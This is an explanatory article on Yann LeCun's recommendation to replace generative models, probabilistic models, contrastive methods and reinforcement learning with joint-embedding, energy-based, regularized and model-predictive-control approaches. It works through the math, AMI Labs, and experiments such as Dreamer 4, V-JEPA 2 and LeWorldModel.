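# Yann LeCun's call to abandon generative models, probabilistic models, contrastive methods and reinforcement learning

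## What LeCun recommends, and to whom

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design still used in phone cameras and medical scanners, as Dina recounts in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). Since 2022 he has been telling other researchers that much of their work will not lead to a machine as intelligent as a person. He recommends that they abandon generative models, probabilistic models, contrastive methods and reinforcement learning, all of which are widely used, and he names a replacement for each.

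The best-known form of this advice is a slide. LeCun showed it at the University of Washington on January 24, 2024, in the Lytle Lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Under the heading "Recommendations" stood four lines, copied here with their grammar intact and a note on the subject of each:

- What a model should predict: "Abandon generative models in favor joint-embedding architectures"
- How it should rate the possibilities: "Abandon probabilistic model in favor of energy-based models"
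- How to train it: "Abandon contrastive methods in favor of regularized methods"
- How a machine should choose its actions: "Abandon Reinforcement Learning In favor of model-predictive control"

Reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and error from rewards, is the only one of the four approaches that LeCun would not abandon entirely. He would still use it when a plan turns out differently from what the machine predicted, to correct either the world model, which predicts what an action will lead to, or the critic, which estimates how bad a situation will turn out to be.

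### How the wording changed

In July 2022 LeCun lectured at a summer school on statistical physics and machine learning in Les Houches, France. A page near the end of his slides, *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence* (2022), is headed "Positions / Conjectures / Crazy hypotheses" and includes the entry "Probabilistic generative models and contrastive methods are doomed." LeCun was milder about reinforcement learning, remarking only that it accounts for almost no learning. The slides contain no list of methods to abandon.

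By the NeurIPS machine-learning conference at the end of that year, LeCun had turned the conjecture into an instruction. Mofijul Islam posted about the four-part list on Twitter, starting an argument that Analytics India Magazine covered in *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning*. The timing was bad for LeCun, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a generative model, only about a week earlier. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist at New York University (NYU), said he was a fan of generative models and probabilistic methods but agreed that reinforcement learning needs world models.

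LeCun answered that people were drawing conclusions from a single slide. He said he had explained in the talk that anyone interested in applications could keep using generative models. The advice was for researchers who want to give machines common sense and the ability to reason.

That reply fits what he has said since. LeCun's slide on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) in the 2024 lecture was titled "Auto-Regressive LLMs Suck!", but it listed writing assistance, first drafts and help with code among the things they are good for.

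In 2025 LeCun added a fifth recommendation to the four, against working on LLMs. He was already giving researchers this advice by May, in a talk in Paris and an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. On September 10, in the NYU seminar *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025), he put it in capitals below the older recommendations: "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs". Like his 2022 reply, the condition limits who the advice is for, so it is not addressed to an engineer building a customer-service bot. In his Lemley Lecture at Brown University on April 1, 2026, *World Models* (2026), he kept all five recommendations and named the audience in the heading: "Recommendations to my fellow AI scientists".

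LeCun closed his keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026 with a shorter list. As the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reported in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), he told the audience to stop struggling with generative models, to stop researching LLMs, and to turn to joint embedding, abstract representations and world models. The reported list does not mention energy-based models, contrastive methods or RL. Because the wording is a reporter's, these omissions are weak evidence that LeCun has changed his mind about any of them.

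Whom the advice applies to depends on what LeCun means by human-level AI. In a lecture at Brown, he defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training, and he dismissed the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence highly specialized. His standard examples are a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours and a 10-year-old who can clear the dinner table the first time someone asks. He granted in the same lecture that AI writes code, passes the bar exam and wins at the International Mathematical Olympiad. None of his recommendations therefore apply to a researcher who wants to build a better theorem prover.

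### The methods in plain words

A video of a car approaching a fork in the road can illustrate all eight methods. LeCun used this scene in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the position paper behind these talks, which JEPA Wiki summarizes on a page of the same name. Let x be the first few seconds of the video and y the next few seconds. The model receives x and has to learn what sort of y to expect.

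In LeCun's usage, a **generative model** predicts y itself. With images, that means predicting every pixel, including each leaf on the trees along the road as well as the car. With text, y is the next token (a word or a piece of one), so LLMs are generative models too. His usage is wider than the everyday one because it depends on what the model predicts, not on whether anybody wants the output. For example, he includes masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, even though researchers often train them for image recognition and have no use for the patches.

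A **joint-embedding architecture** produces representations rather than pixels. An encoder network turns x into a list of numbers, called its representation or embedding, and an encoder does the same for y. Training makes the two lists equal, or makes one predictable from the other. LeCun favors the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which adds a predictor network that computes the representation of y from the representation of x. The representation might include the car's position, speed and heading but nothing about leaves. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who may need to anticipate the other cars but not the position of individual leaves.

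At the fork, x doesn't determine which way the car will go. A JEPA can therefore take another input, a latent variable z, which represents whatever can't be determined from the observations. Here z has two values, left and right. The predictor gives a plausible future for each value, whereas a single prediction would have to pick one future or blur the two together.

A **probabilistic model** gives every possible y a probability, and the probabilities have to add up to one. If the only possibilities were "left" and "right", it might give them 60% and 40%. For video, the possibilities are all the clips that could conceivably come next, and LeCun considers the sums intractable. An **energy-based model** gives each pair of x and y a score, the energy, which is low if the two fit together and high if they do not. The scores do not have to add up to a fixed total. The energy would be low whether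 the car turned left or right, but high if the car became a bus halfway round the bend.

The recommendation to abandon probabilistic models is less drastic than it sounds. In the 2025 seminar LeCun described them as a special case of energy-based models, so he is mainly asking researchers to drop the requirement that a model produce normalized probabilities. Anyone who has adopted a JEPA has more or less dropped it already. At Les Houches LeCun pointed out that a JEPA offers no simple way to get normalized probabilities for y, because its encoder discards information about y and cannot be inverted.

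Contrastive and regularized methods are two ways to train such a model without collapse, in which the encoder gives the same list of numbers for every video. A collapsed model's predictions are perfect but worthless, and it assigns low energy to everything.

A **contrastive method** prevents this with counterexamples. It lowers the energy of the approaching car paired with its real continuation, and raises the energy of the approaching car paired with an unrelated clip, such as one of somebody making soup. A **regularized method** uses a penalty that keeps the representations informative, so it needs no mismatched pairs. LeCun's usual example, and the one he recommended in the 2022 exchange, is VICReg (variance-invariance-covariance regularization). Its penalty rises if different numbers in the representation carry the same information, or if any number hardly varies from clip to clip, as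 is the case for every number a collapsed encoder produces.

Some of the best-known joint-embedding models are hard to classify as either contrastive or regularized. I-JEPA, for images, and V-JEPA, for video, avoid collapse by distillation. One copy of the encoder, the student, feeds a predictor trained to match the output of another copy, the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. This method uses neither mismatched pairs nor an explicit penalty like VICReg's. LeCun classed distillation as a regularized method at Les Houches but listed it separately at Brown. In the 2025 seminar he said its disadvantage was that "we don't completely understand why it works".

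The last pair are two ways for a machine to choose its actions, for example when driving to a destination on the left branch. With **reinforcement learning**, the machine makes the drive many times, receives a reward whenever it arrives, and adjusts its behavior to make the choices that led to rewards more frequent. With **model-predictive control** (MPC), the machine uses a world model to predict the outcomes of several action sequences before it moves, such as braking and steering left or keeping going and steering right. It scores each predicted outcome with a cost function and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. It then carries out the first step, looks at the road again, and repeats the search. A new destination requires a new cost function but no new training, provided that the world model is good enough.

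Suppose the road is icy, and the car slides into the right branch after the world model predicted a clean left turn. LeCun's exception applies here, and the machine uses the failure to correct the world model so that its next predictions allow for ice. If the model had predicted the car's path correctly but the critic had misjudged how bad the result would be, the machine would correct the critic instead.

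### The agent as a whole

LeCun's recommendations are parts of a larger design for an autonomous agent made of six modules. He proposed it in the 2022 paper and has shown the same diagram of it in his lectures ever since.

- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The *world model* predicts the states that would follow from imagined actions.
- The *cost* module computes what LeCun calls "discomfort". Part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed, like a built-in drive. The other part is the critic, which learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future states.
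- *Short-term memory* stores states along with their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest cost.
- The *configurator* sets up all the other modules for the task at hand.

The agent can act in two ways. In what LeCun calls Mode 1, the actor goes straight from the perceived state to an action, as an experienced driver does on a familiar road. In Mode 2, the agent uses MPC to search through the world model for a sequence of actions. These sequences can then serve as training examples for Mode 1, so that the actor learns to produce such actions without the search.

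LeCun also proposes planning at several levels, with the higher levels looking further ahead in less detail. He illustrates this with a trip from his NYU office to Paris. The top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi. In the later lectures he adds guardrail objectives, fixed cost terms that penalize unsafe states at every level. He regards this as safety "by design, not by fine-tuning".

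Much of this does not exist yet. On the "Problems to Solve" slides of the 2025 seminar, LeCun listed large-scale training of world models, hierarchical planning, planning with inaccurate world models, and JEPAs with latent variables. The last item covers the left-or-right variable in the fork example. Researchers who take his advice give up methods that work for some purposes and take on a program that lacks several essential pieces, which is perhaps why he addresses the advice to scientists.

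### AMI Labs

LeCun first gave this advice as chief AI scientist of Meta. He left in late 2025 after roughly 12 years in that post, having told Mark Zuckerberg of his decision in November, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he co-founded and which takes its name from "advanced machine intelligence", his term for the goal. Fortune (2026) describes the company's mission as moving beyond the limitations of large language models.

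The company is based in Paris, and Alex LeBrun is its chief executive. On March 10, 2026, it announced a seed round of $1.03 billion at a valuation of about $4.5 billion, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment firm co-led the round, and Nvidia, Samsung and Temasek also took part. The company also has a New York office in SoHo, around the corner from the café where LeCun was interviewed for Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

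AMI plans to build agents that search for actions using a world model trained on data that LLMs handle badly. At Brown, LeCun gave the example of a modern jet engine, which has more than a thousand sensors. VentureBeat reports that AMI has partnered with the healthcare company Nabla to simulate busy clinical settings.

LeCun's slides at Brown credit many methods to "AMI Labs team members", including I-JEPA, V-JEPA and Barlow Twins, a close relative of VICReg. Most of the links on that slide lead to Meta's websites and code repositories, so the list is a better guide to whom AMI Labs has hired than to what it has produced. Newer work under LeCun's name includes LeWorldModel, a small JEPA world model from March 2026 that he included in the Brown lecture. On October 29 he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which they argue that a small model with the right data forms a better picture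 of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, as Cadot reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026).

LeCun now has a financial interest in his colleagues being wrong. At Brown, he followed his recommendations with a slide about AMI's ambition to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". But he had been making the same four recommendations for about three years before he left Meta, and when he made them in his 2024 lecture, he also showed a slide promoting Llama 2, Meta's large language model.

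## LeCun's case for the four replacements

LeCun's four recommendations follow from one another. A machine cannot predict most of what a camera will record, so LeCun wants it to predict a representation that leaves out the unpredictable parts. A machine built this way cannot easily produce probabilities, so he uses energies. Its training can also collapse, so he needs regularization. He hopes the result will be a world model good enough to plan with, which would replace most learning by trial and error.

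### Predicting representations

Suppose a model has to predict where a car will be after the fork, with −1 for the left branch and +1 for the right. In the training videos, half the cars go each way. If the model can give only one prediction, p, and training penalizes the squared error, its average penalty is

½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)² = p² + 1

This is lowest at p = 0, in the middle of the fork, where no car goes. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), a set of lecture notes from the Les Houches summer school, describes the same problem with images. A model that can give only one prediction learns the average of all the possible images, which is a blur.

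The latent variable z is LeCun's remedy. In a JEPA, the energy of a given x, y and z is the prediction error, measured between representations:

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Here s_x and s_y are the representations of x and y, Pred is the predictor network, and D is a measure of distance such as the squared error. To judge whether y is a plausible continuation of x, the machine looks for the value of z that gives the lowest energy:

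F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

Suppose the representation is the car's position, and the camera then shows the car at 0.9. With z set to "left", the prediction is −1 and the squared error is (0.9 + 1)² = 3.61. With z set to "right", the prediction is +1 and the error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. F is the smaller error, 0.01, and the value of z that produces it also indicates that the car turned right. A model with the single averaged prediction of 0 would have an error of 0.81.

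The difference matters even more when a car goes straight on and hits the barrier between the branches. The averaging model gives this crash an energy of 0, the best possible score, and gives a proper turn an energy of 1. The model with the latent variable gives the crash an energy of 1 and the turn an energy of 0.

LeCun acknowledges in the 2022 paper that generative models can also have latent variables, and that researchers had already used them to make predicted video less blurry. He objects that z must then supply everything x does not determine, so at the fork it would have to specify the movement of each leaf as well as the turn. In a JEPA, the encoder can give the same s_y to all clips that differ only in their leaves. Those clips then have the same energy, and z only has to specify whether the turn is left or right.

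Leaving out detail should also let a machine look further ahead. LeCun points out that drivers can predict their car's path over the next few seconds, but not over a whole journey, because the path depends on traffic lights and other cars. They can still predict roughly when they will arrive. In the 2025 seminar he compared this to physics, where researchers describe a system by a few relevant variables and ignore the rest.

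The argument is much weaker for text, where LeCun accepts that generative prediction works. The next token comes from a finite list, so a model can score every candidate instead of averaging them.

### Giving up probabilities

There is a standard formula for turning energies into probabilities, the Gibbs-Boltzmann distribution from statistical physics:

p(y|x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / Z(x)

The positive constant β sets how sharply the probability falls as the energy rises. Z(x), which is unrelated to the latent variable z, is the total of exp(−βF(x, y′)) over every possible y′. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

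To predict the next token, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 only has to add up 100,000 numbers. For video, the sum has a term for every possible clip. Even a clip of 16 gray frames, each 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades, has 65,536 pixel values, and the number of possible clips has about 158,000 digits. If the values are continuous, the sum becomes an integral over 65,536 dimensions. This integral has an exact solution for some simple energy functions, but generally not when a neural network computes the energy.

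Dawid and LeCun argue that a machine making decisions can do without the normalizing constant Z. To choose between two continuations of the same x, it only needs to find which has the lower energy, because Z(x) is the same for both. Their example is a chess program, which can look for the move with the best score without working out probabilities for all the moves. Dropping normalization also gives researchers more freedom in how they score the possibilities and train the model.

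They concede that this makes uncertainty harder to interpret and separately trained models harder to combine. Energies come in arbitrary units, so an energy of 2 from one model may not mean the same as an energy of 2 from another.

A JEPA poses a further obstacle to computing probabilities because its encoder cannot be inverted. The probability of y would depend on how many other clips share its representation s_y, which cannot be determined from the energy. An invertible encoder would have to keep every detail of the clip, including all the leaves. LeCun dismissed this option at Les Houches in a parenthetical remark, "but then, what's the point?"

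### Preventing collapse

A model that predicts pixels and has no latent variable cannot collapse, because the real video is a fixed target. A JEPA computes its own target and can collapse, so researchers who follow LeCun's advice to stop predicting pixels then have to prevent collapse.

The latent variable can also cause collapse. Suppose z could be any number, and the predictor ignored x and copied z. Setting z to 0.9 would give zero error for the car at 0.9, and setting z to the car's position would do the same for a car anywhere else.

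Contrastive methods prevent collapse by raising the energy of a mismatched continuation, ŷ. One common loss function is the hinge loss:

L = max(0, F(x, y) − F(x, ŷ) + m)

The margin m is the gap that training is meant to create between the two energies. If m is 1, and the real pair has an energy of 0.01 and the mismatched pair 0.3, then the loss is 0.71. The loss reaches zero once the mismatched pair's energy is at least 1.01.

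InfoNCE, another popular loss, compares the real continuation with K mismatched ones at once:

L = F(x, y) + log( exp(−F(x, y)) + Σₖ exp(−F(x, ŷₖ)) )

This works like a multiple-choice test. The loss is close to zero only if the real continuation has a much lower energy than all K mismatched ones. A collapsed model gives every continuation the same energy, so its loss is log(K + 1), the same as guessing at random.

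LeCun's main objection to contrastive methods is that they raise the energy only at the mismatched samples they are given. He says that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. If it takes 10 samples to cover a line, it takes 100 to cover a square at the same spacing, and 10²⁰⁰ to cover a space of 200 dimensions. For a JEPA, the relevant dimension is that of the representation s_y, which may be far smaller than that of the video, but he still considers it too high for efficient training. In the 2025 seminar, he put the practical limit for contrastive joint embedding of images at around 200 dimensions.

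The same objection extends to maximum likelihood, the usual way of training probabilistic models. Dawid and LeCun show that its loss is F(x, y) plus (1/β) log Z(x). Minimizing it lowers the energy of the real y and raises the energy elsewhere, so they count it as a contrastive method. When Z is intractable, researchers have to estimate the second term's gradient from samples. Unless it is constrained, this loss also favors an infinitely deep and narrow canyon in the energy at the training data, so a plausible video that the model has not seen gets high energy.

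Regularized methods limit the amount of space that can have low energy. If the model lowers the energy around the real data, it then has to raise it somewhere else, without anyone having to choose the places. In the 2022 paper, LeCun gives four criteria for training a JEPA this way:

1. s_x should contain as much information as possible about x.
2. s_y should contain as much information as possible about y.
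3. s_y should be easy to predict from s_x.
4. z should contain as little information as possible.

Making s_y more informative can also make it harder to predict. Including the leaves would do both, while an s_y that included nothing would be trivial to predict. The limit on z stops the predictor from copying its answer from z. Researchers can limit z by allowing it only a few values, as at the fork, or by making it low-dimensional, sparse or noisy.

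#### VICReg

Information content is hard to measure, so researchers need a substitute that they can calculate. Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, take a batch of images and make two versions of each, with different crops and colors. A network turns each version into an embedding of 8,192 numbers, and the loss has three terms:

- *Invariance* is the mean squared distance between the embeddings of the two versions.
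- *Variance* is the average of max(0, 1 − S) over the 8,192 numbers, where S is a number's standard deviation across the batch.
- *Covariance* is the sum of the squared covariances between different numbers in the embedding, divided by 8,192.

The variance and covariance terms apply to each set of versions separately. Bardes and colleagues give invariance and variance a weight of 25 each and covariance a weight of 1.

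For a collapsed encoder, the invariance and covariance terms are both zero, the best possible value. But its standard deviations are also zero, so the variance term adds a penalty of nearly 50. If an encoder instead finds one useful number with a standard deviation of 1 and copies it into all 8,192 places, it satisfies the variance term, but the covariance term is 8,191 for each set of versions.

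LeCun compares the two approaches using a table with one row per sample and one column for each number in the representation. Contrastive methods make the rows different from one another, which takes many rows, while VICReg makes the columns different.

#### SIGReg

VICReg can miss redundancy in an embedding, because two numbers can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose a plot of two numbers from each embedding forms an X, so that the second number always equals either the first or its negative. Both can have a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance can be zero, in which case VICReg's penalties vanish, even though the first number determines the second apart from its sign. In the 2025 seminar LeCun said that, more generally, researchers have upper bounds on information content but no lower bounds, so they cannot be sure that a representation contains as much as it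 seems to.

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) demonstrate a stricter method, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization). It pushes the embeddings toward an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a cloud that is densest at the center and spreads equally in every direction.

Balestriero and LeCun chose the isotropic Gaussian because nobody knows in advance what people will use the embeddings for. If someone later fits a linear model to embeddings that are more spread out in some directions than others, the fitted weights vary more from one training set to another. With the usual penalty on large weights, there is also always some task on which the uneven spread gives more biased results. For two nonlinear methods, nearest neighbors and kernel regression, Balestriero and LeCun prove under some regularity assumptions that the isotropic Gaussian gives the lowest bias of any distribution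 with the same total variance.

Comparing two clouds directly takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto random directions, 256 by default, and checks whether the points along each line follow a bell curve. It uses the Epps-Pulley test, which compares the Fourier transform of the points with that of the bell curve. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, a cloud that matches the Gaussian in every direction is Gaussian as a whole. The X fails the test along its diagonals, where half the points land exactly on zero, and a collapsed encoder fails in every direction.

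No training step can test every direction, so SIGReg draws new ones at each step. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones. SIGReg's time and memory use grow only in proportion to the batch size.

The LeJEPA loss is (1 − λ) times the prediction error plus λ times SIGReg, so it has one trade-off to tune and needs no distillation. But the proof concerns the ideal distribution. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) find that SIGReg does not reach this distribution in practice and argue that the distribution is too strict a target.

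### Planning with a world model

In the MPC loop of LeCun's 2022 paper, the machine improves its plans as well as comparing them. It encodes what the sensors show as a state, s₀, and predicts the state after each imagined action, using s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t). It adds up the costs of the predicted states, changes the actions to reduce the total, and predicts again until the plan is good enough. Then it carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts over.

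Suppose a car at position 0 has two steps in which to reach the left branch at −1, and the world model predicts that each steering action will move it by the amount of the action. The cost is the squared distance from −1 at the end. The search starts with no steering, which has a cost of 1, and improves this to two actions of −0.5, which bring the cost to 0. The car carries out the first action, but because the road is slippery, it only reaches −0.4. It then plans again from there and changes the second action to −0.6.

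If the future is uncertain, the machine can run the predictions with different values of z and plan for the average or the worst case. The number of futures grows quickly with the number of steps. Two possibilities at each of ten steps already give 1,024 futures, so the machine has to skip most of them in a long search.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) puts much of LeCun's program into one small system. It trains a JEPA with 15 million parameters on recordings of actions and the resulting camera images. The recordings contain no rewards, and the loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times SIGReg. An image of the goal specifies the task. The system samples random action sequences, keeps those whose predicted final state is closest to the goal's representation, and samples more like them. After carrying out the first few actions of the best plan, it takes in a new camera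 image and replans. Its predictor has no latent variable, and its planning cost includes neither a critic nor guardrails.

#### Why it should need fewer trials

LeCun expects a machine like this to need far fewer trials than one that learns by RL, partly because it can calculate how to improve a plan. In most RL, the reward comes from the environment, and the machine has no access to the function that produces it, so it has to try braking earlier to find out whether that would be better. In LeCun's design, the cost function and the world model are both differentiable, so the machine can compute how a small change in braking would change the predicted cost without moving the car.

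He also thinks rewards carry too little information. Dawid and LeCun illustrate this with a cake. Self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts missing parts of its input, is the cake and provides millions of bits per sample. Supervised learning from human labels is the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and RL is the cherry, with a few bits for some samples. A machine that watches traffic can learn from every frame how cars move. It might then predict that a car taking a bend too fast will skid, which LeCun says an RL system may need thousands of trials to learn.

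The contrast is sharpest with model-free RL, which has no world model. LeCun agrees that model-based RL, which has one, could be much more efficient. But if the machine learns its world model by predicting what it will observe, most of its parameters are learned through prediction, and reward plays a minor part. This is his answer to *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 position paper by David Silver and colleagues. He leaves open how much a machine can learn by watching and how much it has to learn by acting.

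#### What remains for the critic

A machine can only plan a limited time ahead, so it needs the critic to estimate the costs that lie beyond its search. For example, a search ten seconds into the future will not reveal a traffic jam five minutes down the left branch of the road. LeCun keeps this standard component of RL in a design meant to replace most of RL. He notes that the critic's training resembles that of critics in RL methods such as A2C, and at Les Houches he called the module "equivalent to a critic in RL".

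#### Guardrails

LeCun claims that such a machine would be safe by design because of how it chooses its actions. In the 2025 seminar, he added the guardrail costs to a task cost, which measures the distance from the goal, and applied them to every state along the predicted path. If the quickest way to the left branch is across a sidewalk full of people, that plan might have a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 1,000, while waiting for the road to clear has a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost. The machine would then wait, even if nobody had trained it on sidewalks, provided that it could predict the collision and the guardrail covered it.

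In LeCun's design, the guardrails are part of every search, whatever the task. Fine-tuning instead changes a model's tendencies and gives it no separate objective to check each answer against. In the 2022 paper, LeCun argues that the intrinsic cost, which includes the guardrails, must not be open to learning or outside modification, because the machine's behavior could otherwise drift. He also warns against letting the configurator adjust this cost in complex ways, since that could make the safety terms hard to control.

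This is a good argument for putting safety into the objective, but doing so does not guarantee safe behavior. The guardrails apply only to the states that the machine predicts, so they can't protect a pedestrian whom the world model fails to predict. Somebody also has to write a cost function that detects harm in a learned representation, and weight it heavily enough that no task outweighs the penalty. And in Mode 1, the machine acts on learned responses without first checking the action against the world model or the cost, though those responses may come from plans that satisfied the guardrails.

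## The case for the methods he rejects, and the experiments

Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply to LeCun's program in *Critiques of World Models*. They defend generative models, probabilistic objectives and reinforcement learning, but not contrastive methods. They are also building a rival world model, PAN, along the lines they defend. Most of the experiments in this dispute likewise come from people who built one of the competing systems.

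### Generative models

Xing and colleagues agree with LeCun that a world model need not work in pixels. They would have the model predict a representation, as a JEPA does, but add a decoder that turns the prediction into an image, and train the whole system by comparing that image with the one the camera recorded. A JEPA has no such check, because it computes its own target. Its prediction error could be low because it has learned how traffic moves, for example, or because its encoder has discarded most of the information about the traffic.

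They back this with a theorem. Let L_latent be the error between the predicted and actual representations, and L_gen the error between the decoded prediction and the actual image. If encoding a decoded representation gives back the original to within ε, they state that

L_latent ≤ L_gen + ε

A model that predicts images well would then have to predict representations well, but not the other way round. *PAN* (2025), which describes the finished system, uses the theorem to answer LeCun's complaint that reconstruction is wasteful.

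The theorem also needs the condition that the encoder does not stretch distances. Suppose an image is a single number, which the encoder multiplies by 100 and the decoder divides by 100. The round trip is perfect, so ε is zero. If the true value is 1 and the decoded prediction is 0.99, L_gen is 0.01 but L_latent is 1.

The other half of their point still holds, since a small error between representations does not guarantee a small error between images. LeCun could accept that, because he wants the encoder to drop the leaves. The worry is that it will also drop something important, such as a brake light. Reconstruction offers little protection against this either, because a brake light that covers four pixels of a 64-by-64 frame is only a tenth of a percent of the image, while the leaves may be a quarter of it.

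Xing and colleagues also complain that the penalties that prevent collapse are hard to tune. The complaint fits PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model with seven loss terms and noisy training curves, but it is less fair now that LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, has cut the number of weights to tune from six to one.

#### Dreamer 4

LeCun's argument about blurry predictions applies to models that can give only one answer, and current video models can give many. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, builds on a method called flow matching. Training mixes the recorded data x₁ with random noise x₀,

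x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

and the network learns to recover the data from the mixture. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in steps. At LeCun's fork in the road, the best guess from pure noise is the useless average, but once the mixture leans slightly left, the best guess moves left too, and the later steps settle on that branch. Different noise leads to different futures. The noise does the job of LeCun's latent variable z, so his remaining objection to such models is that they waste effort on details such as the leaves.

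Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without letting it play the game. A tokenizer learned to compress and reconstruct video frames, and a world model learned to predict the compressed frames from the player's actions. The agent first imitated the recordings and then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

The goal was to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent trained only on recordings had found one. An agent based on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games after training on the same recordings. OpenAI's VPT, which had learned from 270,000 hours of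 video, mostly got no further than making sticks.

The world model is good enough for a person to play in. Human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. It also learned mostly by watching video, as LeCun says machines should. Having a record of the player's actions for only 100 hours of the video gave 85% of the improvement in one measure of image accuracy that came from having it for all of the video.

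In January 2026 LeCun told MIT Technology Review that a generative model that predicts every detail of the future "will fail", according to Tech Times. Dreamer 4 is good evidence that generative training can produce a useful world model, at least for the block world of Minecraft. It gives little support to predicting pixels, though, because its world model predicts a tokenizer's representations. The tokenizer learns what to include in those representations by reconstructing its input. Xing and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement.

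#### V-JEPA 2

The best comparison for LeCun's side comes from real robots. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, froze an encoder trained on video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with no rewards or task labels. The robot received a picture of the goal and used MPC to find actions whose predicted result had a representation similar to the picture's. The team tested the robot in two labs that did not appear in the training data.

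They compared it with Octo, which learned to imitate demonstrations, and with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generation model, which they adapted to the same robot data and used for MPC in the same way. The success rates in the comparison with Octo are averages over both labs, while each rate in the comparison with Cosmos comes from ten trials in the second lab.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, lab 2 | Cosmos, lab 2 |
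|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | 60% | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. Speed is an advantage of predicting representations because a planner has to run the model again for every candidate.

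The result is weaker evidence about accuracy. Assran and colleagues believed theirs was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and they had to adjust its training to get it to work. The two models also differ in size and training data, as well as in what they predict. V-JEPA 2 also relied on people to supply pictures of two intermediate stages for the pick-and-place tasks, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

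A later system from Nvidia suggests that planning with Cosmos was a bad way to use it. In *Cosmos Policy*, a video model generates the robot's actions directly, along with future images and estimates of future reward. It succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO and 67.1% on RoboCasa, two sets of simulated tasks. These figures can't be compared with those in the table, because Cosmos Policy learned from demonstrations of the tasks, while V-JEPA 2 was tested in unfamiliar labs.

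#### Where small JEPA models break

Maes and colleagues claim that LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on foundation models. The slower system is DINO-WM, which also predicts representations. The tests include no generative world model, so the speedup isn't evidence of an advantage over generative models.

The tests used four simulated tasks. LeWorldModel beat both DINO-WM and PLDM at moving a two-jointed arm and at pushing a T-shaped block into position (Push-T), where its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. It was slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube in three dimensions. It lost to both on Two-Room, the simplest task, in which a dot has to go through a door to reach a target in the next room.

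Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg caused the last failure, because it spreads the embeddings over many dimensions when the task has only two. But in their own measurements, a linear model recovered the dot's position as accurately from LeWorldModel's embeddings as from PLDM's. The embeddings therefore contained the position, and the planner failed to use it.

Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found a similar fault in planners that carry out only the first part of each plan. The usual score depends on the predicted state at the end of the plan, but the machine replans before it gets there. Scoring the predicted state at the point of replanning fixed the problem on both the Push-T and Two-Room tasks. This cannot fully explain Maes and colleagues' result, because their machine carried out the whole plan before replanning, but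 it is another case where the cost function, not the representation, was at fault.

LeWorldModel seems to ignore some surface detail. When an object jumped to another place, the model's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments tested. When an object changed color, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

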